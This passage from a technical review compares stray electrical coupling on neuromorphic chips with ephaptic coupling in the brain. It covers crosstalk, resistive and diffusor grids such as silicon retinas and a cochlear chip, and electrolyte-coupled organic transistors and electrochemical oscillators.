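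*Measurements and analysis of PLL jitter caused by digital switching noise* reports tests of phase-locked loops, analog circuits that keep an oscillator in step with a reference signal, on the same chip as a noisy digital circuit. The tests measured jitter, the small irregularities in the timing of the oscillations. Noise travelled through both the supply and the substrate, and the main cause of the jitter depended strongly on how the supplies were arranged. An oscillator and a silicon neuron both turn small changes in voltage into changes in timing, so this kind of noise should shift the timing of spikes too. The size of the shift would depend on the neuron circuit and the layout.

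Heat acts much more slowly. Every active circuit warms the silicon, and the heat takes about 10 milliseconds to spread a millimetre. On a chip that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain, that is equivalent to 10 seconds of neural activity. Heat can therefore reflect the average activity in part of the chip, but not when each neuron fired.

Temperature changes transistor currents, which changes a neuron's firing rate. Boahen (2019) presented measurements from 484 neurons on Braindrop, a mixed-signal chip. Their thresholds and maximum firing rates differed widely even at a constant 26°C, and their responses to input changed with temperature.

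Some experimental devices use heat on purpose to couple their components. Vanadium dioxide insulates when cool and conducts like a metal when hot. *Thermal coupling and effect of subharmonic synchronization* (2020) describes two vanadium dioxide oscillators linked only by heat spreading through the material beneath them. Thermal neuristors, artificial neurons made from the same compound, also interact through heat. *Collective dynamics and long-range order in thermal neuristor networks* (2023) explains that a neuristor's spike warms its neighbours and can make them fire, but too much heat keeps a neighbour in its metallic state and stops it from spiking. With weaker coupling, a neuristor fires once for every two or three spikes from its neighbour, according to *Reconfigurable cascaded thermal neuristors for neuromorphic computing* (2023). Each device also relies on stray capacitance from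 its cables to spike.

These devices show that a path most engineers treat as a nuisance can carry useful signals between artificial neurons. Crosstalk on a mixed-signal chip may not be useful in the same way, because the material in these devices responds far more sharply to heat than ordinary transistors do. The experiments so far have involved only small groups of neuristors, and *Collective dynamics* notes that effective computation would take a vast network.

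### How engineers suppress it

The usual defence against substrate noise is a guard ring, a ring of contacts that surrounds a noisy or sensitive circuit and carries stray current to ground or a supply. A closed ring works much better than one with a gap. Designers can also put a circuit in its own well, a region of silicon that a junction separates from the rest of the substrate. The junction blocks steady current but has capacitance, so fast noise can cross it. According to a technical article from the chip-design software company Cadence, connecting the isolating layer to a noisy supply makes it a strong transmitter of noise into the circuit it was meant to protect.

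Designers reduce coupling between wires by moving digital lines farther from analog ones or putting a grounded wire between them. They can also use differential signalling, which sends each signal on two wires whose voltages change in opposite directions. The two wires' effects on anything nearby nearly cancel, and a disturbance that shifts both voltages by the same amount disappears when the receiving circuit subtracts one from the other. Separate supplies for analog and digital circuits reduce the effect of voltage drops.

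Neuromorphic engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Point-to-point connectivity between neuromorphic chips using address events* (2000) analyses the digital messages that silicon neurons use and describes simple ways to reduce crosstalk between the analog and digital parts of these systems.

Calibration corrects manufacturing differences between circuits that should be identical, which are a separate problem from crosstalk. *Six Networks on a Universal Neuromorphic Computing Substrate* (Pfeil, Grübl and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from Spikey, an earlier Heidelberg chip. The target membrane time constant, which measures how quickly a neuron's voltage leaks away, was 10 milliseconds in biological terms. The middle 60 per cent of neurons ranged from 10.3 to 22.1 milliseconds before calibration and from 10.6 to 12.0 afterwards. Calibration can also compensate for crosstalk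 that never changes, but not for disturbances that vary with the activity on the chip.

Averaging has a similar weakness. The 2026 work on DYNAP-SE represents each network unit with ten silicon neurons to reduce the effects of mismatch and noise. If the noise in each neuron is independent, averaging over ten neurons cuts it to about a third. But noise from a shared supply or substrate can shift all ten neurons in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shift, just as it doesn't remove the shared effect of a brain field.

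A network can also tolerate some noise. *Reliability of Event Timing in Silicon Neurons* (Kirby, Ribar and Sepulchre, 2021) shows that analog neurons can transmit single spikes and bursts reliably despite their noise and variability. A few millivolts of crosstalk may therefore have little effect on a well-designed network's behavior.

### Crosstalk on BrainScaleS-2

There are few measurements of crosstalk on neuromorphic chips. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) uses BrainScaleS-2 as its example and lists noise from neighbouring circuits as one of the problems of analog computation in general. Hinterding measured a more unusual kind of crosstalk on the same chip, in the memory that holds the neurons' analog settings (*Evaluation of the Calix Calibration and the CapMem Crosstalk*, 2024).

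This memory turns stored numbers into the voltages and currents that control each neuron. The chip has a separate memory for each group of 128 neurons. Hinterding set the value that controls one neuron's membrane time constant to 10, on a scale that runs to just over 1,000. The neuron's time constant differed by 75 microseconds depending on whether the other 127 neurons in its group were also set to 10 or to random values. On this chip, that represents 75 milliseconds of biological time.

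That was an extreme case. In the chip's normal mode, the largest change across the values tested was about 90 per cent, and it occurred only when all 128 neurons shared a value. In an ordinary calibration, no more than about 20 memory cells share a value, and the change never exceeded 20 per cent in that range. The calibration software reduces the problem by adding small random amounts to starting values that would otherwise be identical. Slowing the rising ramp from which the memory generates its outputs also reduced the crosstalk, but it changed the time constant itself.

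This crosstalk is much less like ephaptic coupling than its size might suggest. It depends more on the values stored in memory than on where the neurons are. Setting the other neurons to 8 or 9 affected a neuron set to 10, but setting them to 11 did not. For another setting, the leak potential, Hinterding tested neurons at four positions and found no significant difference between them. The time-constant measurements were also made with synaptic input switched off, so the effect did not come from one neuron's activity reaching another.

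Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how crosstalk or substrate noise changes spike timing on a neuromorphic chip. A fairly simple experiment would be to drive one neuron with a steady current, make unconnected neurons nearby fire, and look for changes in the first neuron's spike times. Repeating the test with equally active neurons further away would show whether distance mattered. To separate the neurons' own effect from that of the digital messages they trigger, an experimenter could send the same messages while the neighbours were silent.

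### Crosstalk and ephaptic coupling compared

Most of the stray paths on a mixed-signal chip at least partly meet the first three tests for field-level coupling, but none is known to meet the fourth:

| Path | Shared medium, with strength set by geometry | Many contributions add up | Acts back on the neurons | Function depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring wires | Partly, since each pair of wires has its own capacitance | Yes | Yes, between adjacent membranes | No |
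| Substrate | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Supply lines | Partly, since the wiring matters more than distance | Yes | Probably | No |
| Heat | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly | No |

The third test is harder to judge than the table suggests, because most of the disturbance comes from the digital circuits rather than the analog neurons. The voltage on a digital wire may change by more than a volt in less than a nanosecond, while an analog neuron's membrane voltage takes microseconds to rise by half a volt. Much of the digital activity, such as the clock and the transfer of settings and data, is also unrelated to spikes. In the brain, by contrast, the currents that produce the field are largely the same ones that carry the neurons' signals.

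In the brain, the direction in which a field pushes a neuron depends on the cell's anatomy and orientation, as in the model by Goldwyn and Rinzel. On a chip, it depends on which wires run past a circuit and whether their voltages are rising or falling. Designers arrange those wires to save space and avoid interference. Users can also assign a network's neurons to different circuits between runs, which changes which neurons are neighbours. A network that relied on crosstalk might therefore stop working if moved to another part of the chip.

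The paper *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* suggests that analog chips could produce their own equivalent of ephaptic coupling. This is physically possible because voltages on a chip can spread through a shared conductor and shift the timing of nearby spikes. But designers would have to make the neurons' own signals stronger than the digital noise and arrange the circuits so that the coupling did something useful.

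No mixed-signal neuromorphic chip is known to use its crosstalk this way, although researchers have evolved circuits on reprogrammable digital chips that exploited stray effects. When engineers want neighbouring silicon neurons to influence each other, they connect them with a network of resistors or transistors.

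## Resistive grids and diffusive networks on analog chips

In a resistive grid, a signal injected at one node spreads to its neighbours and fades with distance. *A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes an artificial retina built around such a grid. The chip had 48 × 48 pixels on a quarter of a square centimetre and used 100 microwatts.

### The silicon retina

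An eye has to work in both moonlight and sunshine, a range of brightness far too wide for a neuron's voltage to follow directly. The retina deals with this partly by comparing the light at each point with the average around it. In many animals, gap junctions join the retina's horizontal cells into a continuous sheet, and the voltage at each point is a weighted average of the light nearby. Bipolar cells pass on the difference between the local light and this average.

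On Mead and Mahowald's chip, each photoreceptor produces a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the light intensity. This voltage drives current through a conductance, *G*, into the nearest node of a hexagonal grid, where resistors connect each node to its six neighbours. An amplifier outputs the difference between the photoreceptor's voltage and the node's voltage.

Doubling the light everywhere adds the same amount to every photoreceptor's voltage, because the voltage is logarithmic in light intensity. The average in the grid rises by that amount too, so the outputs return to their original values. They change briefly first because the grid's capacitance makes its voltage lag. In Mead and Mahowald's tests, a flash made the output jump and then sink as the grid caught up, and it sank further for larger flashes, which raised the average more. Bipolar cells in the mudpuppy, a salamander,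 respond in much the same way.

### How far a signal spreads

A single row of nodes is enough to show how the grid computes its average. Let *V*(*n*) be the voltage at node *n*, *P*(*n*) the voltage of its photoreceptor and *R* the resistance between neighbouring nodes. In the steady state, the current arriving from the two neighbours equals the current leaving through *G*:

[*V*(*n*+1) − *V*(*n*)]/*R* + [*V*(*n*−1) − *V*(*n*)]/*R* = *G*[*V*(*n*) − *P*(*n*)]

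If only one photoreceptor has a signal, *P* is zero everywhere else, and at all the other nodes this becomes

*V*(*n*+1) + *V*(*n*−1) − 2*V*(*n*) = *RG* · *V*(*n*)

If the voltage shrinks by the same factor, *a*, at each step away from the source, then *a* + 1/*a* = 2 + *RG*. When *RG* is 0.01, *a* is about 0.905, so the voltage falls to 37 per cent after 10 nodes and to 0.7 per cent after 50. For small values of *RG*, the distance over which the voltage falls to 37 per cent is about 1/√(*RG*) nodes, so doubling that distance requires cutting *RG* to a quarter.

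The chip picks out edges because that is where the photoreceptor voltage differs most from the grid's local average. With *RG* at 0.01, each photoreceptor contributes about 5 per cent of the voltage at its own node, and its contribution to other nodes shrinks by a factor of 0.905 at each step. Suppose the photoreceptor voltage is 0 on the dark side of an edge and 1 on the bright side. The grid's average is about 0.52 at the first bright pixel and 0.48 at the last dark pixel, so the outputs are about +0.48 and −0.48. Ten pixels further from the edge on either side, the output's magnitude falls to about 0.17, and it approaches zero far from the edge.

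This is also the steady-state equation of cable theory, discretized into nodes. *R* corresponds to the resistance inside a dendrite and *G* to the leak through its membrane. A silicon retina's grid therefore behaves like the inside of a cell, or of many cells joined by gap junctions, rather than the fluid outside.

In a flat sheet, the signal also thins out as it spreads sideways. Vittoz (1994), in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*, gives the approximation

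*V* ∝ *r*^(−1/2) × *e*^(−*r*/*L*)

where *r* is the distance in nodes and *L* is 1/√(*RG*). Designers can choose a different pattern, though. Kobayashi, White and Abidi (1991), in *An Active Resistor Network for Gaussian Filtering of Images*, described a 45 × 40 mesh that also contained negative resistors, circuits that push current in the opposite direction to an ordinary resistor. The mesh spread each input in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) pattern with an adjustable width, and smoothed a whole image in 20 microseconds.

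### Transistors in place of resistors

The manufacturing process that Mead and Mahowald used offered no resistors of high enough value, so they made their own from transistors. This let them adjust the resistance with an external voltage. It also kept a broken pixel from badly distorting the rest of the grid, because the current through a resistor levelled off when the voltage across it exceeded about 100 millivolts.

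A single transistor can also link neighboring nodes in the grid. Below its threshold voltage, a transistor carries a tiny current by diffusion, as charge carriers spread from the end where they are more concentrated to the other end. Boahen and Andreou, in *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses*, point out that ions cross a gap junction in the same way. They call a transistor used this way a diffusor. Its gate voltage sets how easily current passes, much as the number of open pores does in a gap junction, and it works over at least five orders of magnitude of current.

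It may seem odd that transistors can replace resistors, since the current through a transistor is not proportional to the voltage across it. Vittoz's explanation is that the current is the difference between two terms, one for each end of the transistor:

*I* = *I*ₛ[*f*(*V*₁) − *f*(*V*₂)]

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages at the two ends, *I*ₛ is a constant of the device, and *f* also depends on the gate voltage. If one defines a "pseudo-voltage" *V*\* as −*V*₀*f*(*V*), where *V*₀ is an arbitrary constant, the equation becomes

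*I* = *g*\*(*V*₂\* − *V*₁\*)

This is Ohm's law, with *g*\* = *I*ₛ/*V*₀ as the pseudo-conductance. A network of such transistors with a common gate voltage therefore divides currents exactly as a network of resistors would. The real voltages are distorted, but this doesn't matter if the currents are the signals.

Below threshold, *f* is exponential, and each transistor's gate can set its pseudo-conductance separately. The currents can then vary by three to six orders of magnitude while the real voltages vary by only about 0.2 to 0.4 volts. The spreading distance *L* depends on the difference between the gate voltage of the sideways transistors and that of the transistors that act as *G*. With typical values, changing that difference by about 55 millivolts doubles or halves *L*.

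Boahen and Andreou used diffusors to build a retina with 90 × 92 pixels on a 6.8 × 6.9 millimetre chip, with four times the pixel density of earlier designs. The retina has two grids. One connects the circuits that represent cones, the light-sensitive cells, and spreads signals a short way, while the other connects those that represent horizontal cells and spreads signals further. Each cone excites the horizontal cells near it, and they inhibit the cones. A bright spot therefore excites nearby cones and inhibits those further away. The horizontal cells' activity also controls how strongly the cones are coupled. As a result, the area that affects a cone roughly doubled in width for each tenfold increase in light.

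### Spreading synaptic input over many neurons

Boahen's group later used diffusors to reduce the wiring in large networks of spiking neurons. In the cortex, an incoming axon branches and contacts many neighbouring cells. Reproducing this with digital messages takes a separate delivery, and often a separate stored weight, for each target. Neurogrid, a 16-chip system with about a million neurons, instead sends the message to one synapse circuit, and a diffusor grid spreads the resulting current over the surrounding neurons.

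The Braindrop chip uses the same idea, and Neckar, Fok and colleagues (2018) measured how much it saves. The chip has 4,096 neurons in 0.65 square millimetres, with one synapse circuit for every four neurons. Programmers describe a calculation as a set of equations, and software assigns each equation to a pool of neurons. Each neuron should respond most strongly to a particular combination of input values, called its preferred direction, and the neurons in a pool should cover all directions fairly evenly.

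Braindrop sends inputs into the grid only at scattered "tap points", so it doesn't have to store a preferred direction for every neuron or send every input to all of them. If one tap point receives the first input value and its neighbour receives the second, a neuron halfway between them gets a mixture of both and prefers a diagonal direction. For a pool of 256 neurons, four tap points were enough to cover the possible directions almost evenly with two input values, and nine were enough with three. With two values, 90 per cent of directions lay within 0.07 radians (4 degrees) of some neuron's preferred direction.

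The grid reduces messages and memory by a factor equal to the number of neurons per tap point. Neckar and colleagues tried between 4 and 64 neurons per tap point, with two to eight input values, and found only modest losses in coverage. The method works best with few inputs, because the number of tap points needed for even coverage doubles with each extra input value. For typical networks, the chip used 381 femtojoules for the equivalent of one synaptic operation, a figure that reflects both the grid and a separate digital method for sending fewer spikes.

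The neurons on these chips affect the grid only through spikes that the chip routes to a nearby tap point, not through their membrane currents.

### How a grid differs from brain tissue

Current that enters the fluid around neurons stays there until some part of a membrane takes it up. In a retina's grid, some of the current drains away through *G* at every node, and this drain is what makes the signal fade exponentially. Tissue has no such drain. It also extends in three dimensions, so the potential around a current source falls as a power of distance. The table compares a flat grid in which *L* is 10 nodes with a single current source and a dipole in tissue, each relative to its own strength at a distance of 10:

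| Distance | Grid | Single source in tissue | Dipole in tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 26% | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.004% | 10% | 1% |

At distances of 10 to 20 nodes, the grid and dipole potentials are almost indistinguishable, but at 100 nodes the dipole potential is about 250 times stronger. This difference matters when many sources are active together. A large synchronised patch of cortex can produce a measurable potential well outside itself, but in the grid the potential decays exponentially with distance, so no realistic number of distant sources could make up for the loss.

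The sources also differ. A photoreceptor or synapse circuit injects a signal at one point and the drain removes it, whereas a neuron takes in as much current as it releases. The grid of the 1988 retina cannot affect the light that drives it, but a neuron's membrane currents change when the field shifts its voltage.

On Braindrop, a neuron receives the current at its own position, so a signal that rises everywhere increases every neuron's input, whereas a uniform rise in the potential outside a living neuron has no effect on it. The diffusor also spreads signals equally in all directions, and the silicon neurons have no orientation, so a neuron's response depends on its distance from the source but not on the source's direction.

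Most resistive grids are closer to gap junctions than to ephaptic coupling. If the nodes represent the insides of cells, current flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower voltage and brings their voltages closer together. Ephaptic coupling can raise or lower a neighbour's membrane voltage, as in Goldwyn and Rinzel's model. A grid is ephaptic only if its nodes represent the space outside the cells and the neurons respond to voltage differences between nodes.

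The four tests for field-level coupling do not capture this distinction. Boahen and Andreou's retina chip arguably passes all four, although it models gap junctions and synapses. Its signals add up in a shared sheet, with strengths that depend on distance, and the sum acts back on the cones. The chip's sensitivity to contrast depends on that feedback.

### A grid that stands for fluid

The closest known precedent for an ephaptic grid is a chip that models the cochlea, in the inner ear. The cochlea contains fluid-filled ducts separated by a flexible strip called the basilar membrane. Sound moves the fluid, which pushes the membrane, and the membrane's motion pushes the fluid in turn. This interaction produces a wave that travels along the membrane and peaks at a place that depends on the pitch. In *Active Bidirectional Coupling in a Cochlear Chip*, Wen and Boahen represented the fluid with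 two diffusor grids, each 360 nodes long and 13 deep, and the membrane with 360 circuits along their edge. The chip measured 10.9 square millimetres.

These grids have no drain, so *RG* is zero and the equation for a row becomes

*V*(*n*+1) + *V*(*n*−1) − 2*V*(*n*) = 0

This is a discrete form of Laplace's equation, which describes both the flow of an incompressible fluid and the electric potential in uniform brain tissue wherever no membrane current enters or leaves. The grid conducts as tissue does, except that it is two-dimensional.

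In *A Silicon Cochlea With Active Coupling* (Wen and Boahen, 2009), each membrane circuit reads the signal at its own node. This signal represents the fluid's velocity potential at that point, and its rate of change gives the pressure. The circuit uses the signal to calculate how fast its segment of membrane would move, then feeds a current proportional to that speed back into the node. This current changes the signal for all the other segments, so the segments affect each other without a stored table of their connections.

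The chip's function depends on this feedback. A 4-kilohertz tone produced its largest response near segment 85, and a 500-hertz tone near segment 178, because the lower tone's wave travelled further before it peaked. This is field-level coupling by the four tests, though the grid models a fluid and the units are resonating segments of membrane rather than neurons. The chip also has six spiking neurons per segment, but they only convert the membrane's motion into 2,160 streams of pulses and put no current into the grid.

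Watts had already modelled the fluid with a resistive network on a cochlear chip in the early 1990s, and Van Schaik and Fragniere (2001), in *Pseudo-voltage domain implementation of a 2-dimensional silicon cochlea*, simulated a version that used transistors. In one earlier chip, segments coupled only through the modelled fluid interfered with each other and lost 25 decibels of gain, which cut the response to about an eighteenth. Wen and Boahen countered this by adding direct connections between neighbouring segments, which pass currents representing the forces of the ear's outer hair cells. These connections raised the gain by 18 decibels, or about eightfold. The chip still fell short of their simulations because random differences between transistors made neighbouring segments differ abruptly, which reflected part of the wave.

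### What an ephaptic grid would need

To turn a fluid grid into an ephaptic one, an engineer would replace the membrane segments with neurons that each touch the grid in at least two places, one for the dendrite and one for the cell body. When a synapse excited the dendrite, the neuron would draw current out of the grid at the first node and return the same amount at the second. At each node *i*, the grid would then obey

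Σ(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)/*R* = −*I*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the neighbouring nodes *j*, and *I*ᵢ is the total current that neurons release at node *i*. Another circuit would compare the neuron's two nodes and shift the voltage of its cell body by

Δ*V* = *k*(*V*_dendrite − *V*_body)

In a compact living cell, *k* would be one half. Drawing current out at the dendrite lowers the potential there, so Δ*V* would be negative. Neurons with excited dendrites would therefore slightly inhibit the cell bodies of neighbours pointing the same way.

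The effect could easily be as strong as it is in the brain. Suppose neurons lie side by side in a long row on a square grid, with five nodes between dendrite and cell body, and each neuron drives one nanoampere through resistances of one megohm. If all the neurons are active together, the current runs straight from one end of the cells to the other, and the two ends differ by 5 millivolts. Each cell body shifts by 2.5 millivolts, which is 0.5 per cent of a 500-millivolt range and close to the relative effect of a brain field of one volt per metre. If only one neuron is active, its current spreads along many routes, and its two ends differ by only about 1 millivolt. Synchronous activity would therefore strengthen the field, as it does in tissue.

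In a flat grid without a drain, the potential of a dipole falls in inverse proportion to distance rather than to distance squared, so the coupling would reach further than it does in a brain. Pseudo-voltages cannot change sign, according to Vittoz, so a diffusor grid would need either a constant background current or a second grid for negative signals. The grid would also have to settle faster than the neurons. A signal takes roughly *n*²*RC* to spread over *n* nodes, where *C* is the capacitance of each node. With *R* at one megohm and *C* at 10 femtofarads, it would cover 100 nodes in about 100 microseconds. That is fast enough for a chip that runs at the speed of biology, but on a chip that runs 1,000 times faster, it would be equivalent to a tenth of a second of biological time.

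A resistive grid would need far fewer connections to sum ephaptic effects than a model that links every pair of neurons. *Can Ephapticity Contributes to the Brain Complexity?* (2024) describes a software model in which every pair of neurons has its own ephaptic weight, set by the distance between them. For 4,096 neurons, that comes to nearly 17 million weights if each direction counts separately. A hexagonal grid with one node per neuron needs about 12,000 links, and the currents add at each node.

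An ephaptic grid would also let researchers remove the field's effect on the neurons, by setting *k* to zero, while leaving every synaptic message unchanged. Any change in what the network could do would then be due to the ephaptic term. Nobody can do this experiment cleanly in a living brain. No chip appears to have been built this way, although the literature on analog circuits is large and may contain an obscure example. Designers have mostly used grids to smooth images or deliver synaptic input efficiently, and neither purpose requires neurons to feed their membrane currents back into the grid.

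## Devices that share an electrolyte

An electrolyte is a liquid or gel that conducts electricity through moving ions. Salt water and the fluid between neurons are both electrolytes. Devices immersed in the same electrolyte can affect each other without wires or a grid between them, whether or not their designers want this.

### Organic electrochemical transistors

Most devices of this kind are organic electrochemical transistors. The channel is a thin strip, usually of the polymer blend PEDOT:PSS, between two metal contacts. PEDOT carries current as mobile positive charges called holes, and PSS has fixed negative charges that balance them. A third electrode, the gate, sits in the electrolyte that covers the strip. A positive gate voltage pushes positive ions from the electrolyte into the polymer, where they replace some of the holes in balancing the charge on the PSS. With fewer holes, the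 strip conducts less well.

Cucchi, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *In Liquido Computation with Electrochemical Transistors and Mixed Conductors for Intelligent Bioelectronics*, use a simple formula for the current along the channel:

*I* = *G*₀ [1 − (*V*g − *V*d/2)/*V*p] *V*d

*V*d is the voltage along the channel, *V*g is the gate voltage, *G*₀ is the channel's conductance with no gate voltage, and *V*p is a constant of the device. When *V*d is very small, the current falls to half its value at zero gate voltage when *V*g is half of *V*p, and stops when *V*g reaches *V*p.

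In ordinary silicon transistors, each gate controls one channel through a solid insulator. In a shared liquid, every gate affects every channel, and the channels also gate each other. If the voltages change slowly and the liquid conducts well, distance makes almost no difference. Distance matters for brief pulses because the ions have to charge the channel through the liquid, and a longer path has more resistance. Charging typically takes tens of milliseconds, so a short pulse can change a nearby channel and leave a distant one almost unaffected.

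Sharing an electrolyte makes conventional circuits hard to build. Cucchi and colleagues explain that even a two-input logic gate is difficult to make in a common liquid. Some engineers instead give each transistor its own drop of electrolyte, and others print solid electrolyte onto each one.

### Sixteen devices in salt water

In *Neuromorphic device architectures with global connectivity through electrolyte gating*, Gkoupidenis, Koutsouras and Malliaras (2017) used the interaction in a 4 × 4 array of PEDOT:PSS channels on glass, each 50 micrometres square and 5 millimetres from the next. Insulation covered the metal wires, so only the polymer touched the salt water. Each channel had its own input, a voltage applied at one end, and its own output, the current measured at the other.

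In the first test, a single electrode changed the voltage of the whole liquid. As the voltage rose from 0 to 700 millivolts, the outputs of all 16 devices shrank, and in fairly salty water (100 millimolar) they fell almost to zero. The electrode's position made little difference. In deionised water, which contains very few ions, the same voltage only partly suppressed the output.

Gkoupidenis and colleagues compare this to the way hormones and ion concentrations regulate whole networks of neurons. It is a poorer model of ephaptic coupling, because a uniform rise in the potential outside a neuron does not affect the cell. The polymer channels do respond to such a rise, because wires hold their ends at voltages set outside the liquid.

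The second experiment is closer to ephaptic coupling. Gkoupidenis and colleagues disconnected the common electrode, applied a pulse of 100 millivolts to the input of one device and measured the output of another. The pulse produced about 5 per cent of the current that the second device's own input would have produced. Diluting the salt a hundredfold cut this to about 2 per cent, and in deionised water the effect disappeared. They call these links soft connections because no wire joins the two devices.

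Diluting the electrolyte weakens coupling in the array, whereas a more resistive fluid strengthens ephaptic coupling in brain tissue. The instruments fix the array's voltage rather than its current, so a higher resistance only slows the ions that charge the other channel.

The team then used soft connections to detect coincidences. They sent half-volt, 10-millisecond pulses to three devices and recorded the output of a fourth. The liquid combined the signals, with no wires from the three inputs to the fourth device. The output was largest when all three pulses arrived together, and it had smaller peaks when only two did. The combined response was slightly larger than the sum of the separate ones. Since the fourth device has no firing threshold, a later circuit would still have to check whether the output was large enough to count as a coincidence.

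A later device from Koutsouras, Hassanpour Amiri and colleagues is a multiplexer, a circuit that lets several inputs share one line. It uses the spread of signals through the liquid to tell inputs apart, identifying each one from how the transistors respond over time and across space. It therefore doesn't need the addresses that conventional multiplexers assign to inputs.

### A rhythm from outside

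The 2017 array could also act as if it had a clock. As the voltage on the liquid rose and fell, signals passed through the devices only during part of each cycle. In one test a cycle took nearly 17 minutes, and in another the main frequency was 1 hertz.

*Functional Connectivity of Organic Neuromorphic Devices by Global Voltage Oscillations* (2019) applied the same principle to devices with independent, random inputs. A common oscillation in the electrolyte synchronised their outputs at a particular phase. The paper compares this to the way neurons lock to brain rhythms, and the comparison holds as far as timing is concerned. If every device lets its input through only during the same part of the cycle, the outputs will cluster there even though the inputs are unrelated.

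However, the experimenters supplied the oscillation, and the devices could not speed it up, weaken it or stop it. In the cortex, the neurons that follow a rhythm also produce it. The 2019 experiment therefore resembles a brain slice in an applied alternating field more than a slice producing its own field. Paschalis Gkoupidenis said in Advanced Science News' *Brain connections* (2019) that the next challenge was to bring such global effects into real computing, for example to link distant parts of a circuit briefly.

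### Organic neurons that spike

Devices must be active to generate a shared signal themselves, and a polymer channel alone only passes on what it receives. *Organic electrochemical neurons and synapses with ion mediated spiking* reported the first spiking neurons built from organic electrochemical transistors. The design most relevant to ephaptic coupling is in Sarkar, Lieberth and colleagues (2022), *An organic artificial spiking neuron for in situ neuromorphic sensing and biointerfacing*. It needs only two transistors, a few resistors and a capacitor, and fires 6 to 40 times a second, depending on the capacitor.

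This neuron is very sensitive to the liquid around it. The team applied a slow oscillation to the electrolyte, and the neuron fired bursts of spikes during the phase when the voltage exceeded its threshold. At the threshold, a change of 1 or 2 millivolts was enough to produce occasional, irregular spikes. Strong electrical noise in the liquid turned regular firing into irregular bursts. Adding 2 per cent more salt could also make a silent neuron fire, but that is a chemical effect rather than a field effect.

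The experiment resembles the one in which Anastassiou and colleagues used a pipette to apply a field to rat neurons. It shows that the artificial neuron responds to small voltages in the liquid, but it used only one neuron, and a signal generator supplied the voltages. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that later networks could communicate through a shared electrolyte, without synapses.

More recent organic neurons are smaller or easier to manufacture, and their designers have generally kept them apart. AlphaGalileo's *Plastic nerve cells become more advanced* describes a single-transistor neuron from Linköping University in 2025. In Prudnikov, Yoon and Kleemann (2026), *SOMA*, 63 neurons fit on a piece of glass 25 millimetres square. Each oscillates at about 50 hertz and has its own printed patches of solid electrolyte. Each neuron's output stage is meant to stop connected neurons from oscillating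 in step and to make signals travel in one direction only. To connect the neurons, Prudnikov and colleagues propose growing thin polymer branches that would act as wires.

According to the review *Neuromorphic iontronic devices based on soft ionic conductors* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), ephaptic coupling "remains largely unexplored" in electronic neuromorphic devices because engineers regard the crosstalk it would require as a fault. The review recommends combining synaptic and ephaptic signals in future hardware.

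### Oscillators that make their own signal

The clearest case of devices that couple through a liquid by their own activity comes from chemistry. Jia and Kiss (2017), in *Decoding Network Structure in On-Chip Integrated Flow Cells*, placed nickel electrodes in a narrow channel of flowing sulphuric acid. They applied a constant voltage, but the current from each electrode rose and fell spontaneously.

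The oscillation depends on two kinds of feedback. As the voltage at the nickel's surface rises, the current falls. With less current, less voltage drops across the acid, so the voltage at the surface rises further. An oxide film on the metal adjusts more slowly and eventually reverses the change.

Two electrodes in the same channel affect each other because their currents share a path through the acid. When one draws more current, more voltage is lost along that path, leaving less to drive the reaction at the other. This coupling synchronised the oscillations of two electrodes 2.4 millimetres apart, although each changed the other's rhythm by at most about 0.05 radians per second, which is under 2 per cent of the speed of a half-hertz rhythm. Oscillators that already run at nearly the same rate need only weak coupling to synchronise, which is also why a weak brain field might matter.

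In a channel with six electrodes about 2 millimetres apart, the three furthest upstream settled at 0.476 hertz. The next two ran at 0.520 and 0.534 hertz, and the last at 0.601 hertz. Synchrony therefore depended on position, as expected of coupling through a shared medium.

The coupling also depended on the measuring equipment, which held each electrode's voltage constant relative to a reference electrode in the liquid. When Jia and Kiss moved the reference electrode from one end of the channel to the other, the influence ran only downstream and the two oscillations fell into opposite phases. Brain tissue has no such equipment, and the anatomy of the cells sets the direction of an ephaptic effect.

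Confining the liquid seems to matter. The channel was only 200 micrometres wide and 100 deep, so the acid in it had a substantial resistance. In *Random heterogeneity outperforms design in network synchronization* (2021), nickel wires placed well apart in acid showed no noticeable synchrony, and the researchers had to couple them through an external feedback circuit. A network of 80 nickel wires in *Frequency synchronization induced by frequency detuning* used added resistors. Confined space also strengthens the field effects in the fish's Mauthner cell and the hairs on a fly's antenna.

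So far the nickel electrodes do not compute anything. Jia and Kiss suggest that a larger network could store and recognise patterns, perhaps inside a sensor or battery. They also advise on preventing the coupling, since it distorts measurements in ordinary electrochemical devices.

Some oscillators affect each other without wires or a liquid. The vanadium dioxide devices described earlier do this through heat. Spin-torque oscillators, tiny magnetic devices in which a current makes the magnetisation rotate, can do it through their magnetic fields when close together. As in the nickel experiment, the devices themselves generate the heat or field that couples them. Spin-torque oscillators run at around a billion cycles a second, which Sarkar and colleagues consider far too fast for exchanging signals with living cells. Their magnetic coupling also has no counterpart in the brain.

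### How close these devices come to brain tissue

The polymer arrays and the nickel electrodes meet different parts of the definition of field-level coupling:

| System | Shared medium, with strength set by geometry | Many contributions add up | Acts back on the units that made it | Function depends on that feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymer array with soft connections | Yes, for brief pulses | Yes | No, because instruments fix the inputs | No, coincidence detection needs only the sum |
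| Polymer array with a common oscillation | Partly, since position hardly matters | No, there is one source | No, an outside source drives the liquid | No, synchrony depends on the outside drive |
| Nickel electrodes in a channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | None demonstrated |

The nickel electrodes also need power from outside, but only as a constant voltage. This voltage does not create their rhythm, just as a neuron's steady energy supply does not create its rhythm. In the polymer arrays, by contrast, removing the outside signal would remove the rhythm.

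The number and spacing of the devices are bigger obstacles to a closer imitation of the cortex than their speed. The transistors in *SOMA* switch in half a millisecond, and Cucchi and colleagues cite a response time of 31 microseconds for another design. Even the nickel electrodes, at about half a hertz, are in the range of the cortex's slow oscillation during deep sleep. But the arrays have only 16 polymer devices or six electrodes, millimetres apart, whereas neighbouring neurons in the cortex are tens of micrometres apart and tens of thousands lie beneath each square millimetre.

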